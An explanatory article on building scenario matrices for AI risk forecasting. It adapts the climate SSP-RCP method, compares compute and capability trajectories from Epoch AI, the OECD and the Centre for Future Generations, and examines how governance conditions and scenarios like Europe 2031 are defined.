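# Scenario matrices for AI risk forecasting: combining technical and governance drivers

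## What a scenario matrix is and where the method comes from

A scenario matrix is a table for studying a future that depends on several uncertain things. In a matrix for AI risk, one axis lists possible courses for the technology, and the other lists possible courses for law, international relations, company conduct and public opinion. Each cell combines one of each, such as rapid technical progress under weak regulation, and the analyst asks how likely serious harm would be in that case. The harms considered range from AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks to extreme concentration of power and the loss of human control over AI systems. Business planners were drawing two-by-two grids of futures decades ago, but climate research has the most elaborate version of the method, which makes it the obvious model for an AI matrix.

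A *forecast* puts a probability or a range on an outcome, such as a 20% chance of some event by 2035. A *scenario* describes one way the future could unfold, with causes and consequences in order, and need not include a probability. A *driver* is an uncertain factor that affects the outcome, such as algorithmic progress or an international agreement on AI. The analyst gives each driver a few possible states, such as slow, medium and fast progress, then combines the states of different drivers in every possible way. Each combination is a *cell*. Two drivers with three states each make nine cells, and adding a third such driver makes 27. The state of a technical driver is often a *technical trajectory*, which is an assumed course of computing power, algorithms and AI capability over time. The governance equivalent is a *governance pathway*, an assumed course of law, diplomacy, company conduct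 and public response.

Scenario matrices combine drivers because the effect of one may depend on another. Suppose a country requires outside safety tests that take six months. If a new generation of AI systems arrives every two years, six months is a short delay and the tests have a fair chance of catching problems. If systems improve every few weeks, the results describe a system nobody uses any more. The same law is therefore much more useful in one cell of the matrix than in the other, which a single story that fixes both the law and the pace of progress cannot show.

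People who have to act on forecasts have a related complaint. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their review, for the American research organisation RAND, includes the observation that a 20% forecast tells an official little about whether any particular action would shift the 20%. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions: how would the projected course of AI change under a different investment or diplomatic policy? A *conditional forecast* of this kind, the probability of an outcome on the assumption that a stated condition holds, is exactly what goes into a cell. They also advise planners to treat AGI forecasts as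 defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible and consequential without waiting for agreement on the odds. (Large language models did the primary drafting of the review, as RAND discloses; its researchers directed, checked and revised the text.)

### The weakness of a single storyline

Some of the most widely read work on the future of AI is written as a single step-by-step story. The usual objection is that such a story can be likely to go wrong somewhere even when each step is likely to be right. If a story has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

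Independence is a strong assumption. If a single underlying cause settles all ten steps together, the chance of the whole story can be as high as 90%, and if the steps tend to exclude one another, it can fall to zero. An author needs the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. If those conditional chances are each 90%, the chance of the whole story is 35%, without assuming independence. It is also easy to read too much into a low result, since every detailed future is improbable, including the one the critic prefers. A low probability is a serious problem only when someone recommends an action that works only if every step happens.

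That is roughly the charge against *Europe 2031* (June 2026), a novella by Michiel Bakker, Daan Juijn, Judith Dada and other AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. It is about a European Commission official and a technology entrepreneur. In the story, American AI models pull far ahead, Washington and Beijing ban open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download), and in 2029 the United States rations computing power and halves Europe's share. By 2031, according to Schaefer (2026) in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Washington threatens to cut off computing power unless it gets control of ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines chipmakers depend on, and Europe gives in. As a remedy, *Europe 2031* proposes a very large programme of data centres in Europe, built with American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models.

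The authors say that the storyline is not a prediction, and that they tried to make it internally consistent and traceable to present trends. Dada, introducing *Europe 2031* on her blog, described it as "an exercise in disciplined imagination". The recommendations are real enough, though, and Kaltheuner (2026), in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, argued that they rest on five premises, all of which need to hold:

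- AI transforms the whole economy within years, with little friction.
- The best models keep a real and lasting lead over the rest.
- That lead makes money for the companies that own it.
- Economies that merely use the models gain too, after paying for them.
- Europe can still play a key role in robotics and industrial AI.

Kaltheuner attached no probabilities to the five premises. If they were independent and each 90% likely, all five would hold 59% of the time; at 80% each, 33%. Both figures are probably too low for the probabilities assumed, because the premises are linked. If cheap models catch up with expensive ones, for example, the lead and the profits from it disappear together. The data-centre plan also seems to need fewer than five premises. It depends little on whether American laboratories grow rich, so long as European firms gain from using the models, and Kaltheuner herself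 calls that gain the bet on which the entire scenario rests. Her stronger point is that the scenario describes in detail what happens if the premises are true and Europe fails to act, but not what happens if Europe acts and they are false.

Other critics replied with their own stories. Von Thun opened *what europe 2031 gets wrong* with a Europe that borrows hundreds of billions of euros to subsidise American data centres, many of which stand idle when the AI bubble bursts, and then loses access to American cloud computing anyway in a quarrel over Greenland. His point was that the same technique can lead a reader to the opposite conclusion. Weiler (2026), in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, thought the choice of story "a bit arbitrary" because others would rest on premises that are just as hard to refute, and she wanted the assumptions stated openly. One commenter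 replied to her that a fire alarm is different from a fire-safety report.

A better defence than the fire alarm is that critics of a detailed story have to say which step they reject, whereas a claim like "AI will change everything" is too vague to dispute so precisely. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the influential scenario *AI 2027*, similarly argues that many policy proposals sound good only until somebody has to write down what happens next. Its example is a planned agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development. While writing the story, the group noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to build it. Readers can test a scenario in the same way. In *Most Questionable Details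 in 'AI 2027'*, a critic singles out, among other things, the claim that a fictional laboratory is making algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, which he found plausible but too fast.

The dispute over *Europe 2031* partly supports the defence, since Kaltheuner's five premises are exactly the list of contestable steps that a good story should provoke, but she had to identify them herself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario follows one path and doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, and that people rate an event as more likely once they can easily imagine it. The group responds by writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, similarly sets several futures for Europe side by side on the ground that linear projections are inadequate. Crossing the drivers is more systematic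 because it includes combinations that no scenario writer happened to think of.

Two of the disputed drivers are enough to show the difference. The table gives the likely outcome for the plan to host American data centres under each combination of the two.

| | The United States keeps access open | The United States rations or cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| **The best models keep a decisive lead** | Europe runs the best models at home, at prices their American owners set | The world of *Europe 2031*: the plan works only if hosting the machines gives Europe leverage |
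| **The lead stops paying, because cheap models catch up or the market crashes** | Europe has paid dearly for something that became cheap, as Kaltheuner fears | Idle data centres, and the cloud cut off as well, as in von Thun's story |

In this layout, the argument in the upper right cell is quite narrow. Juijn told Schaefer that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only those on European soil. Kaltheuner replies in effect that Washington rations computing power in the story as a routine decision under scarcity, which no negotiated guarantee could prevent. Juijn, in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, expects American companies to lose interest in European customers if computing power becomes very scarce, whereas von Thun counts access to the European market among the continent's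 strongest bargaining advantages. Scarcity of computing power could therefore be a third dimension of the table.

The table also helps in interpreting the news. Two days after the novella came out, according to Schaefer, the US government demanded that Anthropic, an American AI company, block foreigners from its latest model, a kind of restriction that its authors had not expected until 2029. The demand is evidence for the right-hand column but does very little to show which row the world is in, although admirers of the novella took it as a sign that the story was coming true.

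### How climate researchers built their matrix

Climate research has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Warming in 2100 depends on population and how people live, on what governments do about emissions, and on how the atmosphere and oceans respond. Different disciplines study each of these. Three papers in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2014 set out a common matrix. Detlef van Vuuren and co-authors described the matrix itself, Brian O'Neill and co-authors described the societies along one of its axes, and Elmar Kriegler and co-authors described the policy assumptions that connect the two axes.

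The societies are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs. Each consists of a narrative and figures for population, urbanisation and GDP. O'Neill and his co-authors arranged them by how hard it would be for each society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Both are fairly easy in SSP1, a world that turns towards sustainability, and hard in SSP3, a world of nationalism and slow growth. SSP4 is a deeply unequal world in which advanced industries could cut emissions but the poor would struggle to adapt. SSP5 is a world that grows rich on fossil fuels, so it can afford to adapt but would find it hard to cut emissions. SSP2 is in the middle on both.

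The other axis shows the Representative Concentration Pathways. Each pathway traces greenhouse gas concentrations over time and ends at a stated level of *radiative forcing*, which is the change since 1750 in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space, in watts per square metre. The levels used for 2100 range from 1.9, which requires drastic emissions cuts, to 8.5.

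To fill a cell, researchers choose a society and run it through an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, energy and land use to emissions. The first run includes no climate policy and gives a *baseline*, which is the emissions, and the resulting forcing, that the society would produce without such policy. The researchers then choose a lower level of forcing and add assumptions about how ambitious governments are, what policy instruments they use, and whether they act together or late and separately. They use the model to look for a way to reach that level, and it outputs the resulting energy system and cost. Climate models are then used to estimate the warming from those emissions. Researchers who study impacts can combine that warming with the same society's wealth and population to estimate who suffers from it.

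The baselines leave out climate policy so that researchers can add it separately. If SSP1 already contained a carbon tax, a researcher who added one would count part of it twice, and nobody could separate the effect of the policy on emissions from the effect of the kind of society. This separation is imperfect because people in SSP1 protect the environment in many ways, and some of those measures reduce emissions whatever their purpose. The baselines also leave out damage from climate change, though some scientists involved in the last assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now want the narratives to include climate impacts.

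Some cells stay empty. No model could hold forcing to 2.6 in the SSP3 society at any price the models allowed, because there was too little cooperation and clean technology spread too slowly. Only SSP5 burns enough fossil fuel to reach 8.5. An empty cell reflects the limits of the models and doesn't prove that the combination is impossible, but a government can still learn from it that the kind of world it lives in can put a climate target out of reach.

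Researchers fill the grid unevenly. In its work on cutting emissions, the IPCC's last assessment drew on more than 2,000 global scenarios, most of them built on SSP2. Its physical science report concentrated on five cells of the grid.

| Scenario | Society | Forcing in 2100 (W/m²) | Warming in 2081–2100, best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Sustainability | 1.9 | 1.4 °C | 1.0–1.8 °C |
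| SSP1-2.6 | Sustainability | 2.6 | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.4 °C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Middle of the road | 4.5 | 2.7 °C | 2.1–3.5 °C |
| SSP3-7.0 | Regional rivalry | 7.0 | 3.6 °C | 2.8–4.6 °C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Fossil-fuelled growth | 8.5 | 4.4 °C | 3.3–5.7 °C |

The five scenarios lie close to a diagonal of the matrix. Both the society and the forcing change between SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5, so a difference in deaths from heat, for example, could come from either. Only the top two rows hold the society fixed, and the 0.4 °C between them is the effect of stricter climate policy alone. Cells chosen along a diagonal can therefore become a few separate stories that don't show the effect of each driver. The IPCC also declined to say how likely each of the five was, a choice that other researchers dispute.

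The grid is slow to fill and goes out of date. Much of the impacts research available for that assessment still relied on an older generation of climate projections, because each research group has to wait for the previous group's output. CMIP7, the next round of coordinated climate modelling, uses a new design that names scenarios by their course of emissions (high, medium, low and variants of these) instead of by a forcing figure. Its top scenario lies below the old 8.5 scenario, which the designers now consider implausible given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

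### Where the comparison with AI fails

The climate matrix leaves out AI, as Henrik Carlsen and other researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) pointed out with Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in a 2024 commentary in *One Earth*. According to SEI's summary, they argue that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. The data-centre plan in *Europe 2031* shows how large one such effect could be. Kaltheuner estimates that it would put 55 gigawatts of AI computing in Europe, compared with about 2 today, and that running it continuously would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024.

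Applying the climate method to AI meets a more basic obstacle, because AI risk has no agreed quantity comparable to radiative forcing. In the climate matrix, forcing links a society's emissions to the warming they produce, so an economist and an atmospheric physicist who both write "4.5" mean the same thing, and one can use the other's results. Sharing such quantities also lets climate scientists divide the spread of their projections among emissions, models and natural variability. The nearest candidate on the technical side of AI risk is *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It measures an input to AI systems, and there is no accepted formula for deriving the probability of a catastrophe from it, or for expressing a law or a treaty in the same units.

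Even the most debated AI capability has no fixed definition. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two sound like nearly the same event. Different wordings of a question about the same milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Wording doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. What one team calls "rapid progress" may therefore be the middle row in another team's matrix, and averaging their results cell by cell would be a mistake unless both had stated their definitions.

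A partial remedy is to define the rows by observable thresholds. Sarma and colleagues suggest two as triggers for revising plans: AI systems that independently complete software projects of several weeks, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either could separate one technical trajectory from the next. Neither includes an estimate of harm, so the number in each cell must still come from expert judgement or from a model whose assumptions someone is willing to defend.

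## Turning compute and algorithmic progress into technical trajectories

The technical axis of an AI scenario matrix usually starts from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer's new training run uses five times as much computing power as last year's, and better algorithms need only a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. The new run then has fifteen times (5 × 3) the effective compute of last year's.

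If both rates hold for four years, effective compute grows by a factor of $15^4 = 50{,}625$, the product of 625x from physical compute and 81x from algorithms. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, does the same calculation with compute growth of 4x to 5x a year and gets 12x to 15x a year. It calls this an "effective capability gain", although the figure measures inputs rather than capability. For comparison, it cites solar installations, which grew 1.5x a year between 2001 and 2010.

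Growth factors are easier to combine when written as powers of ten, because the exponents add. Growth of 15x a year is 1.18 powers of ten, with 0.70 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. Uncertainty about the rate accumulates each year, so if estimates of the annual growth factor run from $g_{\text{low}}$ to $g_{\text{high}}$, the possible outcomes after $n$ years span $n \log_{10}(g_{\text{high}}/g_{\text{low}})$ powers of ten.

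### How fast each factor grows

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4x a year for a broader group of notable models since 2010. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026.

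Training compute has grown faster than chip sales, partly because developers train for longer and partly because the leading laboratories are expanding faster than everyone else. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. Training time has grown about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but if the top laboratories hold a much larger share of the world's chips, as Epoch AI thinks they may within a few years, total chip production will limit them more directly. Someone building a scenario matrix can therefore defend any annual growth rate in training compute from 2.5x, if it grows only as fast as chip supply, to 5x, if the recent trend persists.

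Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Researchers fix a level of performance and work out how much less compute a later model needs to reach it, so the estimate depends on the level chosen, the task and the kind of compute. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, cites a study in which the training compute needed for a fixed accuracy at predicting the next word halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x.

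By another estimate, the compute needed to run a trained model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2x a year, excluding hardware improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools this figure with three estimates for training and gets 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. The underlying sources differ by a factor of ten, and in Tadepalli's model of AI research this rate contributes more uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

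Some published figures are much larger, but they measure how quickly it gets cheaper to match what an earlier model could already do. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the ability, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by the Centre for Future Generations. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a test of language understanding fell 280x between 2022 and 2024. Developers who are catching up know the target is reachable and can train a small model on a large one's answers. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept thinner margins. The pace of catching up matters a great deal for misuse because it affects how soon a dangerous ability becomes cheap, but it doesn't show how much further the best model will advance.

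The estimates near 3x also refer to levels that some model had already reached, but they are probably closer to what a frontier trajectory needs because they exclude hardware prices. The choice of estimate makes a clear difference after four years. The last row of the table uses 60x a year to illustrate fast catch-up, which is well within the range of the price falls.

| Growth rate | Low | High | Range after four years, in powers of ten |
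|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.5x | 5x | 1.2 |
| Efficiency, Tadepalli's range | 1.5x | 7.5x | 2.8 |
| Efficiency, with a catch-up rate as the high case | 3x | 60x | 5.2 |

The range for algorithmic progress spans 5.2 powers of ten, a factor of about 160,000, largely because it treats two quantities as one. Choosing a single definition narrows it to 2.8 powers of ten, which is still more than double the range for compute. An analyst who builds three detailed cases for chip supply and only one for algorithms is probably focusing on the smaller source of uncertainty.

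The two factors may not be independent either. Hobbs and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most important recent algorithmic advances did little for small models and a lot for large ones. If so, a stop in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and a trajectory that pairs flat compute with very fast efficiency gains may not be possible. But another analysis they cite finds that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. While this remains unsettled, multiplying the two rates is an approximation that works best near the scale at which researchers measured them.

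### Trajectories defined by compute

An analyst can reduce all this to a few rows of a matrix by specifying either how the inputs grow or what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date.

The Centre for Future Generations took the first route for part of its scenario set. Its scenarios include events up to April 2025 and fall into five families. Each family has an initial growth rate for the size of the year's largest training run and a factor by which that growth slows. The slowdown represents shortages of electricity, advanced chips and good data, as well as communication delays between chips as training runs get larger. The starting point is $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 3 model.

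The written explanation of the slowdown can be read in more than one way. In the Plateau family, growth starts at 2.5x a year and the slowdown factor is 0.7. If the factor multiplies the growth rate each year, growth falls to 1.75x, then 1.2x, then 0.86x, so the largest training run shrinks in the fourth year. If it multiplies the powers of ten gained each year, growth falls to 1.9x, 1.6x and 1.4x, and always stays above 1x. The table gives the totals for both methods, before any adjustment for particular events.

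| Family | First-year growth | Slowdown factor | Four-year total, factor applied to the growth rate | Four-year total, factor applied to powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5x | 0.7 | 5x | 10x |
| Big AI | 3x | 0.8 | 21x | 26x |
| Diplomacy | 3.25x | 0.85 | 42x | 43x |
| Arms Race | 3.25x | 0.875 | 50x | 50x |
| Take-off | 3.5x | 0.9 | 80x | 74x |

The choice of method makes little difference for the fast families but doubles the result for Plateau. A shrinking run would suit the Plateau story in which developers train no new large models in 2028, but it would be odd in the other, in which companies rush a year later to train closed models as a defence against cyberattacks. Anyone who reuses the projections should take the yearly rates from the Centre's table rather than derive them from the factors.

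All five families start with growth rates below the 5x a year that Epoch AI measures. These rates look low for the first year or two, though they are close to the 3.4x that *AI 2027* projects for the leading company. They are easier to defend over a longer period, because growth of 5x a year from Grok 3 would pass $10^{29}$ operations in 2028. The Centre takes that figure, which Epoch AI projects will be feasible by 2030, as an upper bound.

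A bigger problem for a matrix is that very different scenarios have almost the same compute. Compute in Diplomacy and Arms Race differs by less than a fifth after four years, although governments cooperate in one and race in the other. The two Plateau stories share the same growth assumptions, so a row labelled "2.5x a year, slowing" would have to contain both a quiet AI winter and a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks.

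### Why compute is a poor guide to capability and risk

The Centre for Future Generations warns that compute and capability are "not directly correlated". The same compute produces different results depending on whether developers use it for initial training on vast amounts of text or for later training in step-by-step reasoning. Results also depend on the quality of the data, and developers may choose to make a model cheaper and more reliable instead of more capable.

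OpenAI's 2025 models show how loosely a model's size is tied to its performance. The company marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's. Yet Hobbs and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a site that compares models by popular vote, did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. GPT-5 cost about the same to use as GPT-4o, which weakly suggests that it was not much larger, though companies set prices for many reasons. It scored 99.6% on a secondary-school mathematics competition, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. LMArena voters did not prefer GPT-5 either, perhaps because few of them needed help with competition mathematics. Even the order in which the models rank therefore depends on the measure used.

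The share of progress attributed to algorithms also depends on how capability is measured. In the study of next-word prediction, algorithms account for 5% to 40% of the improvement, and the rest comes from larger models, more data and more compute. For the length of task that a system can complete, Tadepalli uses an estimate of 46%. A forecaster who uses one of these figures to convert effective compute into capability can't assume that it holds for the other measure.

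Task length, or the *time horizon*, is now the most common measure for translating compute and algorithmic progress into capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then finds the task length at which a given system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours. The measure is easy to understand and has grown roughly exponentially for years, so it is convenient to extrapolate.

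Benchmarks for narrower skills are also useful, but they stop being informative once systems score high enough. The Centre for Future Generations tracks the automation of AI research with RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. It starts from a best score of 0.75 in 2024, adds 0.2 to 0.25 a year in fast scenarios, and expects the benchmark to stop being informative just before 1.7. At 0.25 a year, a system would reach that score in less than four years, well before the scenarios end.

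An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer because new tests can replace exhausted ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one open-ended scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, shows the best ECI score rising 14 points a year since the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The points don't convert directly into hours of work or money, so the index is better for detecting a change of pace than for describing what a system can do.

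None of these indicators measures risk. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders if they get it first and attackers if anyone can download it. Even a capability's usefulness is hard to infer from tests. Hobbs and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI coding tools sped programmers up by about a quarter, and another in which experienced developers took about 20% longer with the tools while believing they were faster. The rows of a matrix can describe what AI systems can do, but access, safeguards and defences belong mostly on the other axis.

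### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues take the second approach and define their trajectories by what the best AI systems can do in 2030. They rate systems on nine scales, from language to robotics, on which 5 is roughly human level. Systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. The best systems in 2030 still score 2 or 3 if progress stalls, and score 4 or 5 if it accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate time horizons, using a different rule for each trajectory.

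| Trajectory | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030, 50% success | Tasks using a computer in mid-2030, 50% success | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours | Discovery of antibiotics |
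| Progress continues | Doubles at a constant rate, every seven months for software | 24 days | More than a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

A day in this table is 24 hours, because the calculation uses a month of 43,830 minutes. Two days is 48 hours of human work, more than a normal working week, and 24 days is 576 hours, or over 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. The accompanying text describes the "continues" trajectory as tasks of roughly a month, but for software the calculation implies more than three months of full-time work.

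Small changes to the rules have large effects. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before and the first takes seven months, then all later doublings fit into a limited time:

$$7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

Mathematically, the horizon becomes infinite in under six years. The paper sensibly stops at one month, where in its view task length is no longer a useful measure, and it calls the 10% acceleration relatively arbitrary. Its accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 at 30%, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

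The trajectories have no assigned probabilities. The experts consulted mostly expected performance in line with the two middle trajectories, but all of them considered a wide range plausible, and some included a stall or superintelligence in that range. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks.

### The trajectories against the results of 2026

The OECD's evidence ends in October 2025, so we can test it against a year of later results. The stall scenario, as originally dated, has already proved wrong. It starts from a software time horizon of 137 minutes and allows one doubling, to 274 minutes, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 had already reached 217 minutes in the paper's own data, which left little room below that limit. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Anthropic's Claude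 Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

That result is also ahead of the "continues" trajectory. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and METR evaluated the early Mythos version in March 2026, so a doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about seven hours. The lead is hard to quantify because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, but the result is still too high to fit a plateau at the 2025 level.

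The ECI supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. Epoch AI's figures put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. In a stall, scores would be nearly flat. The November figure of 14 points a year is weaker evidence because it averages over the period since late 2024 and could hide a recent slowdown.

Hobbs and colleagues say that progress might stay rapid until 2027 and then stop, which would look quite different from their original stall. From 16 hours in March 2026, a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach 48 hours in early 2027. If progress stopped there, software capability in 2030 would match the "slows" trajectory, but it would have jumped early and then stayed flat instead of rising gradually. A government would have less than a year to adapt, compared with four years under "slows". A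 row called "stall" therefore needs to specify when progress stops and at what level of capability.

The meaning of "continues" also depends on which period's trend is extended. Tadepalli cites METR's 2026 estimates of the doubling time, 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. Over four years, doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 116, and doubling every 131 days multiplies it by nearly 2,300. At the faster pace, GPT-5's horizon of 217 minutes would grow to the OECD paper's one month in 2028. A team that merely extended the trend since 2023 would therefore put capabilities in its middle row that the OECD paper reserves for acceleration.

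One year of data can't distinguish continuation from acceleration. Under the OECD rules, starting from GPT-5, the two trajectories reach time horizons of about 12 and 13 hours after a year. By the time they have clearly diverged, the faster one may have passed the longest task anyone can test. The rate at which doubling times change is a better way to tell them apart than the horizon itself, and evaluators will need longer tasks to measure it.

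Both sets of trajectories are also awkward to copy into a matrix because they already contain some governance. Hobbs and colleagues list deliberate or accidental effects of policy among the possible causes of a stall, a slowdown and an acceleration. In the Centre for Future Generations' projections, compute growth drops after a major AI incident in the Diplomacy scenarios and after an invasion of Taiwan in a scenario called Hot War. If an analyst crossed these rows with a column for strict regulation, the matrix would count some of the regulation twice, as it would if a climate baseline already included a carbon tax. The rows need to describe compute, algorithms and capability under a stated default policy, so that the columns can describe any departure from that policy.

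## Describing governance and society as alternative pathways

The columns of the matrix, which describe departures from the default policy, are harder to define than the rows because governance has no unit of measurement. Two analysts who multiply the same figures for compute and algorithmic efficiency get the same result, but they have no agreed way to calculate whether one AI law is twice as strict as another.

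Governance states have no natural order either, so the order of the columns depends on which harm the analyst is forecasting. One future might combine strict national laws with a bitter race between the United States and China, and another might combine loose laws with close cooperation between the two governments. An analyst who worries mainly about careless products will prefer the first, while one who worries about a military race will prefer the second. Releasing models openly can also raise one risk and lower another. It helps criminals, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, but it also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to monopolise the technology.

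The axis also has to cover binding law, its enforcement, international agreements, the number of leading developers, the open release of models, rivalry between states, and public reaction. Even if each of these seven factors could take only two values, there would be $2^7 = 128$ combinations. The factors don't reliably move together, so "strong governance" could describe dozens of these combinations. For example, a country can pass a law and never enforce it, and companies can act without a law, as some did when they paused training after the incidents of 2026.

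Reactions to a policy can matter as much as its text. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI policy simulations built from 1,233 laws and other instruments, uses as its running example the American export controls of October 2022, which barred sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, foundries and allied countries replanned their supply, and China responded with its own controls. A column that recorded only the existence of export controls would miss most of this, so it needs to describe a course of events as well as the laws.

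### Turning a label into a test

The Centre for Future Generations made its governance states testable by giving each a true-or-false condition. It started with 25 uncertain factors and kept nine as core parameters. One of these, a multilateral AI safety agreement, is true if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, establish a binding framework that restricts the development of models above some threshold of compute, risk or capability. The framework may ban such models or let only designated international companies build them.

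This condition is much better than "strong international cooperation" because it excludes summit declarations, which bind nobody, treaties that China stays out of, and promises to share accident reports, which leave development unrestricted. It still leaves room for argument about how to count the EU. The United States, China and the EU are enough if each of the EU's 27 members counts as a country, which makes 29, but another 17 governments have to join if the EU counts once. The condition also sets no minimum strictness for the threshold, so a ban on models far larger than anyone plans to build would satisfy it.

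The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, used a different test in *AI and the Next Global Order*, its 2026 survey of foreign policy experts. One question asks how likely it is that a multilateral treaty on frontier AI will be in force by 2035. To count, the treaty must impose legally binding obligations and include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, roughly like the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards. CFR set no minimum number of countries and did not require any particular country to join. Some hypothetical agreements would pass one test and fail the other.

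| Hypothetical agreement | Centre for Future Generations' test | CFR's test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 countries, without the United States and China, accept binding limits and inspections | Fails | Passes |
| The United States, the EU, China and 17 other countries accept binding limits, with no inspections or penalties | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and China alone accept binding limits and inspections | Fails | Fails, unless a two-country treaty counts as multilateral |

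A forecaster therefore can't enter experts' probability for CFR's treaty in a matrix that uses the Centre's definition. The two-country treaty is the most awkward case because it would probably fail both tests, yet it could reduce some risks more than either of the larger agreements, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. For forecasting risks from the most advanced systems, a better condition would drop the minimum of 20 and require every country with a frontier developer to take part.

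The Centre's other conditions have different problems. "Powerful open-weight models" becomes true when someone publishes the parameters of a model trained with more than $10^{27}$ operations, about twice the compute of Grok 3. This fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, after two years a model trained with about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations performs as well as a $10^{27}$ model did at the start, but publishing it would not meet the condition. A threshold tied to capability would last longer, though coders would have to agree on a benchmark.

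The wording of a definition can matter more than its threshold. The Centre defines a public backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. In a March 2026 survey, 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. Somebody who remembered only the percentage could easily record this as a backlash, even though wanting more regulation is a much weaker position than wanting AI progress to stop.

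Even careful definitions can be inconsistent or incomplete. The Centre's list defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation of the discarded combinations describes it as at least one year. Neither version specifies how to measure a one-year lead. A gap of 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about a year's progress at the recent pace, could count as one. Forecasting tournaments reduce disputes over measurement by naming in advance the source that will settle each question, and a scenario team could do the same for its columns.

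### The axes that other projects chose

The OECD, RAND and CFR each used two axes, neither of which was the pace of technical progress. The Centre built its scenarios from a longer list of factors, as the UK government did in its AI scenarios for 2030.

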